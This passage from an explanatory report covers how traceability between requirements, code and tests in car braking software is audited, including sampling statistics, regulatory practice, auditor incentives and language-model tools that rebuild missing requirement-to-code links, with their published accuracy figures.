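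The main objection to generated citations is that a wrong one can still look complete. If an agent writes `suppress_repeat_brake` and cites SR-12, the code compiles because the requirement exists, and Panda's checking program finds nothing wrong. The function now passes the upward check for gaps, which it used to fail, so a reviewer loses the one clue that nobody asked for the function. Panda's experiment didn't test this kind of error, although it seems a natural mistake for an agent that must cite something on every line.

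Combining several checks can reduce the risk. A program can flag invented requirement numbers and lines without citations, as Panda recommends. For citations of real requirements, *ReqToCode* suggests asking a language model whether the code plausibly does what the requirement says, and sending doubtful cases to a person. Checking a given citation is easier than searching a whole program for missing links. But the checking model may miss the same errors as the first model, especially if both are versions of the same model.

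Engineers can also break the code on purpose and rerun the tests for the cited requirement, a technique called mutation testing. If they disable `suppress_repeat_brake`, T-31 still passes, because it involves only one pedestrian. Either the citation is wrong or SR-12 lacks a test that covers the function, and both possibilities are worth investigating. But if the agent also wrote a test that requires the software to ignore a second braking request, and cited SR-12 there too, disabling the function would make that test fail, and the false link would look well supported.

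A person still has to read SR-12 and notice that it doesn't mention ignoring requests. At 30 seconds per citation, checking a program with 600 cited lines would take five hours, and the reviewer would have to start again if the agent rewrote the file. A carmaker could save much of that time by asking for one citation per function and having someone other than the agent check each function that can delay or cancel braking.

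## How is a trace audited, and can missing links be rebuilt?

The person who checks an AI agent's citations usually works for the company that wants to release the software. An auditor comes from outside the team and has far less time, so most of the auditor's skill is in choosing which links to check. Sometimes hardly any links exist, and somebody proposes rebuilding the missing ones.

### An audit in five steps

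Suppose an auditor examines release 4.3 of the braking software before the carmaker installs it.

1. Fix the baseline. The auditor notes the digest of the release, 7c1e, and compares it with the digest in each test result. R-31 names b05a, so it belongs to release 4.2.
2. Choose the requirements with the worst hazards behind them. Here that means every requirement under H-1.
3. Follow each one down to the code and the test result, and read both ends of every link. SR-12 specifies 1.4 seconds, so the auditor opens `decide_brake` and looks for that number.
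4. Choose functions and settings at random and follow each one up to a reason. If the choice falls on `suppress_repeat_brake`, the auditor finds no requirement and asks the supplier why the function exists.
5. Repeat some of the tests instead of accepting the reports.

Repeating T-31 exactly as the supplier wrote it would not catch a mistyped 0.4, so the auditor should also write at least one test from the text of SR-12 alone.

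US aviation reviewers work similarly. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) describe sampling as the "primary means" of assessing software data, and their first example is a trace from system requirements through design, source code and object code to test results. Reviewers may also interview engineers and watch tests, which is easier at the developer's site. To verify the baseline, inspectors check that the developer took the right files from its library, followed the approved build instructions and loaded the version named in the records. The guidelines set no sample size. How closely reviewers look depends on factors such as the software's level, its novelty and the applicant's experience.

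The timing of an audit also matters, because a supplier can remove `suppress_repeat_brake` far more cheaply when the development work is reviewed than after the final build. The draft *Handbook for Object-Oriented Technology in Aviation (OOTiA)* (2004), which was not official policy, lists questions for reviews of the plans, the development work, the tests and the final build. At the development review, reviewers were to ask whether the developer's way of tracing would identify unintended functions.

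### How many links are enough?

Suppose the trace has 2,000 links. The auditor counts a link as wrong if the code doesn't do what the requirement specifies, or if the test doesn't check that requirement. If the auditor checks about 300 randomly chosen links and finds none wrong, the 3/n rule for tests without a failure gives 95% confidence that at most 1% of all the links are wrong. The table gives exact figures for a very large trace. With only 2,000 links, the auditor could check slightly fewer.

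| Wrong links found in the sample | Sample needed to claim "at most 5% wrong" | Sample needed to claim "at most 1% wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The auditor has to choose a row before starting. An auditor who plans to check 299 links, finds one wrong and then continues to 473 has given the supplier two chances to pass, and the real confidence drops to about 92%. The figures assume that the auditor recognises every wrong link. An auditor who recognises only four in five would need to check 373 links and find no errors, instead of 299.

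A good result can still leave 20 wrong links, which is 1% of 2,000, and the calculation gives every link equal weight. If the only wrong link is the one from SR-12 to the mistyped threshold, a random sample of 299 has a 15% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would need to check 1,900 links. For this reason, in step 2 the auditor checks every link under the worst hazards and samples randomly from the rest.

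Auditors can't find missing links by sampling the existing ones. They can sample functions instead, but if they pick 60 of a release's 1,200 functions at random, the chance of picking `suppress_repeat_brake`, which has no link, is 5%. A simple program can list every function without a link, so the auditor's time is better spent on functions that have one, where a person must judge whether the stated requirement is the real reason for the code.

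### Auditing a learned component

The network that recognises pedestrians has no function for the auditor to open. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine learning audit as an examination of the model's inputs, outputs, decision-making and training data.

For SR-15, the auditor could take images from each slice, have someone relabel them without seeing the original labels, and compare the two sets of labels. Sampling by slice is essential because only 300 of the 24,000 night images show unlit, wet roads, so a random sample of 300 night images would include about four of them. To trace upward, the auditor picks training images at random and asks which part of the data specification each one serves. To repeat the test, the auditor runs the network whose weights have the digest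 e41a on images that the carmaker has never had, since the developers may have used their own test set many times.

The auditor will probably have to calculate many of the figures, too. Foalem and colleagues analysed 85 public projects that had paid some attention to privacy, fairness or similar concerns. The developers did not log the measurements needed to audit these, including whether a model makes more mistakes about one group of people than another. Someone auditing the braking network would want that comparison for children and adults. A carmaker with a safety case to defend may log more than these projects did, but the study gives no evidence either way.

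### What can an audit of documents miss?

An auditor who sees only documents can discover that R-31 belongs to the wrong release, but not that the programmer typed 0.4.

Nguyen, Sacré and colleagues (2026), in *Ponderarium, a place for Cyber Physical System conformity assessment*, argue that EU product rules in general have this weakness. Before a manufacturer can put the CE mark on a product, it typically has to document how it built the product, and either an outside body or the manufacturer itself assesses the documents. Nguyen and colleagues write that an accredited body would not analyse whether a driver-assistance system really conforms until after a crash.

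This is too sweeping for cars, since EU approval authorities also have vehicles tested before sale. It fits a scandal over breast implants better. The French company PIP filled implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, the inspection company that assessed PIP's quality system, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never inspected the implants or PIP's business records. In Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that such an assessor had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine devices, but had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. The EU's newer Medical Device Regulation requires surprise audits of most manufacturers that need an outside assessor, with tests on a sample of devices. But these audits are only required once every five years, and a company may release software sixty times in that period.

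Nguyen and colleagues propose checking the product's code directly. Their tool, Ponderarium, searches source code for text relevant to a legal requirement, and each check is labelled with the requirement it came from. They tested it on a published hobby project that measures a patient's pulse and temperature. Of 52 checks based on the Medical Device Regulation, the device passed 2 and failed 27, and the tool marked the other 23 as not applicable.

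A "not applicable" result can be wrong. For example, the tool checks for a high-heart-rate alarm only if it finds a function called `readHeartRate`. If the programmer had called the function `getPulse`, the tool would have skipped the check and reported "not applicable", even if the monitor had no alarm. Reported failures can be wrong for similar reasons, and when Nguyen and colleagues read the code themselves, they found measurements that the tool had missed. The counts come from one uncertified device and from checks that the researchers wrote themselves, so they are weak evidence about medical devices in general.

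Reading the code did reveal that the monitor sends the patient's data to an outside website, protected by a single 16-character key. Ordinary testing would miss this, because a tester could feed the monitor an artificial pulse, see the right number on the screen and pass it. An auditor therefore needs to run the product to check that it works in the cases tried, and also to read the code, which can show what else the product does.

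### Who checks the auditor?

After 200 correct links, most people start to skim. Certifiers also tend to accept partial traces, as Cleland-Huang observed, and an audit can become a formality. A supervisor can measure how often the auditor misses wrong links by planting some in the auditor's copy. If the auditor finds 16 of 20, they catch about four in five, and the sample has to be larger to make up for the misses. Knowing that some links are false also gives the auditor a reason to keep reading.

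A harder problem is that an auditor who depends on a carmaker for next year's contract has a reason not to delay this year's release. In US aviation, the FAA can delegate desk reviews and site visits to authorised people outside the agency, some of whom work for the manufacturer, as at Boeing. The best argument for delegation is that these people know the product and the agency could never hire enough engineers to replace them. One stated purpose of the agency's own reviews is to monitor them, which can work only if its staff examine some of the same evidence.

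Pollution audits provide unusually good evidence about how auditors' pay affects their reports. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists randomly assigned auditors to some factories instead. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others would repeat some of their measurements. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show which mattered most.

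A regulator could copy the arrangement for software by collecting fees from carmakers and choosing the auditors itself. A randomly assigned auditor may know nothing about brakes, so the regulator would have to draw from a list of qualified people, which may be short. A judgement about a link is also harder to recheck than a reading from a chimney. But a second auditor can rerun test T-31 quite easily, so regulators could start by rechecking tests.

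### Rebuilding links from words

Auditors often have too few links to sample. None of the seven projects that Rempel and colleagues checked had a complete set. Researchers have tried to recover missing links automatically since the 1990s, according to *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery* (Hey and Frattini, 2026). The early methods compared words.

In the simplest version, a program counts the important words in each text, treating "braking" and "brake" as the same word. The table shows invented counts for SR-12 and for the names and comments in two functions.

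| Word | SR-12 | `decide_brake` | `suppress_repeat_brake` |
|---|---|---|---|
| time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| collision | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| request | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| brake | 1 | 1 | 2 |

To compare two columns, the program multiplies them row by row and adds up the results. It then divides by the length of each column, which is the square root of the sum of its squares. Texts with no words in common score 0, and texts with the same words in the same proportions score 1:

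SR-12 and `decide_brake`: 4 ÷ (√5 × √4) ≈ 0.89

SR-12 and `suppress_repeat_brake`: 5 ÷ (√5 × √9) ≈ 0.75

Both scores are high. The program would probably link SR-12 to the function that carries it out and also to the one that can defeat it, because both functions are about brake requests.

Later methods represent meaning as well as words, so they can match "halt" with "stop". According to *R2Code* (2026), many recent tools work in two steps. A search program picks a few likely pieces of code, and a language model then judges each one.

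### How good are the rebuilt links?

Researchers score these tools against links that people have already made. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) used three such collections in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*. One is eTour, a tourism system with 58 use cases (descriptions of how someone uses the system) and 116 code files. Of the 6,728 possible pairs, 308 are true links. One of their methods proposed 1,141 links, of which 269 were true.

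Precision is the share of proposed links that are true: 269 ÷ 1,141 = 23.6%.

Recall is the share of true links that the tool proposed: 269 ÷ 308 = 87.3%.

Either score alone can be misleading. A tool that proposed all 6,728 pairs would have perfect recall but a precision of 4.6%. Researchers therefore often combine precision (P) and recall (R) in a score called F2, which is 5PR ÷ (4P + R). F2 gives more weight to recall because a reviewer can reject a false link but will never see a missing one. For the precision and recall reported above, F2 is 56.7%.

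The two-step tools can never recover code that their search leaves out. On Dronology, a system for flying drones, a search for the 20 most similar files per requirement missed 217 of 393 true links. To avoid this problem, Banerjee and colleagues gave the language model GPT-5 all the code at once. In another version, one copy of the model argued for links, a second argued against them, and a third decided. The percentages below are averages over the three collections.

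| Method | Precision | Recall | F2 | Drone links found, of 393 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, then judge each file | 43.6% | 42.3% | 41.5% | 95 |
| Read all the code, propose every plausible link | 17.8% | 80.9% | 46.3% | 274 |
| Debate, propose every plausible link | 24.5% | 71.0% | 49.5% | 198 |
| Debate, with more cautious instructions | 35.8% | 60.2% | 50.8% | 141 |

Banerjee and colleagues recommend the third method as the best balance, although the fourth has a slightly higher F2. The drone results are the most relevant to cyber-physical systems but also the weakest. The method with the highest recall still missed 119 links, and a reviewer would have to read its 1,499 proposals to find the 274 true ones, which would take about 50 hours at two minutes each.

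In *TraceLLM*, Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026) studied links between documents, excluding source code. They tested eight language models in early 2025 and refined the instructions step by step.

| Collection | What the links connect | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM1 (aerospace) | Requirements and design | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| EasyClinic (healthcare) | Use cases and test cases | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
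| EasyClinic (healthcare) | Use cases and interaction diagrams | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| CCHIT (healthcare) | Requirements and regulations | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

TraceLLM had a higher F2 than the other methods the researchers ran on the same data, on every collection except CM1, where an earlier method scored 0.69. TRAIL, which learns from a project's existing links, has a published F2 of 0.95 on EasyClinic, but its developers did not release how they had divided the data, so that score is not directly comparable with TraceLLM's. TraceLLM's results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers changed the question from whether a design element fulfils a requirement to whether it "directly" fulfils it, one model's precision rose from 0.38 to 0.49 with no loss of recall. A smaller model rejected nearly every pair when its instructions included the same word.

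The highest figures come from a narrow task in the car industry. Niu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *TVR*, studied requirements for the fault codes a car stores when something goes wrong, such as when one computer stops receiving messages from another. Their tool shows a language model similar pairs of requirements that engineers have already marked as valid or invalid. On 2,132 pairs, it judged existing links with 98.87% accuracy, and it identified 502 missing links with a correctness of 85.50%. All the higher-level requirements followed one of four patterns, which makes the task much easier than finding the code behind an arbitrary sentence.

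These scores may understate what current tools can do, because GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and the models in TraceLLM are older. The people who made the answer keys may also have overlooked links, in which case some proposals counted as false are correct. On the other hand, the scores may be too high, because several of the collections have been public for years and the answers may have been in the models' training data.

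The missing links are not random either. Hey and Frattini marked 28 kinds of writing problem in 189 use cases and ran five recovery methods on those use cases. Use cases that included implementation details were easier to trace, although textbooks usually treat such details as a fault. A well-written safety goal like SG-1 describes the outcome without specifying the implementation, so a tool may have the most trouble tracing the requirements that matter most after a crash.

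### Tests without links

Some missing links would be easy to avoid. *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (Folorunsho and Reza, 2026) surveyed 26 studies of tools that turn written requirements into tests. Only three of the tools produced a formal record of which test came from which requirement, and all three needed requirements in a restricted form or a template. None of the studies that relied fully on generative language models reported such a record.

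A tool that writes a test from requirement SR-12 could save that number with the test. If it doesn't, somebody may later have to pay for a recovery tool that produces a best guess at the link. The survey covers research prototypes, so commercial products may do better, but a buyer should ask whether they save the link.

### Resemblance is not reliance

In one of TraceLLM's experiments, a model compared a requirement and a design description that both mention a ring buffer, a block of memory that a program fills from start to end before returning to the start. The requirement was to make data available through the buffer, and the description explained how a ring buffer knows when it is full. The model linked the two similar texts, but the answer key did not, because the description did not fulfil the requirement.

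After an accident, even a correct match can mislead. Suppose the supplier runs T-31 on release 4.3 a week after the crash and files the pass as R-52. A recovery tool searching for the evidence behind the approval of release 4.3 picks R-52 because the release numbers match. But the safety manager signed the approval weeks earlier and cited R-31, a result from release 4.2. The rebuilt trace links the approval to a test of the right release, so an investigator who trusted it would miss the manager's mistake.

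A link recorded before the approval is evidence that someone asserted the connection at that time. It may still be false, and the person may have filled in the field only to satisfy a certifier. To establish that the manager relied on a result, the investigator needs further evidence, such as an approval that cites the result. Even an accurate rebuilt link can't show this reliance, because it comes from a comparison that nobody had made when the manager signed.

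One partial exception is when a tool finds an old email in which the programmer of `suppress_repeat_brake` mentions SR-12. The email would be good evidence of what the programmer had in mind, but the tool would only have helped to find it.

Rebuilt links are also easy to slant. If one word in the instructions can change the answer, each side in a lawsuit can try different wordings and present the result it likes. A court should therefore ask for the exact instructions, the model version and the results of every attempt. A company that adds rebuilt links to its trace should mark them as rebuilt and date them, so that nobody mistakes them for records from the time of the decision.

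For questions about the software, the date of a link hardly matters. An investigator who wants to know which of 184 files might affect braking can start with the links a tool proposes and read the code. *ReqToCode* points out that recovery produces only probable links, which people have to confirm, and cannot guarantee a complete set. That is acceptable in a search as long as nobody assumes the files the tool left out are irrelevant. A carmaker with an old, untraced system can also rebuild its links before the next release and have engineers check them. From then on, those links record what the engineers knew when they approved later versions.

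Auditors can use recovery tools to check existing traces. Niu and colleagues' industrial partner spent several weeks a year checking its links by hand, and a tool can flag the ones that look doubtful. If it flags 100 of the 2,000 braking links, the auditor should read all 100 but must leave them out of the random sample when estimating the error rate. Flagged links are more likely to be wrong than the rest, so including them would make the whole trace look worse than it is.
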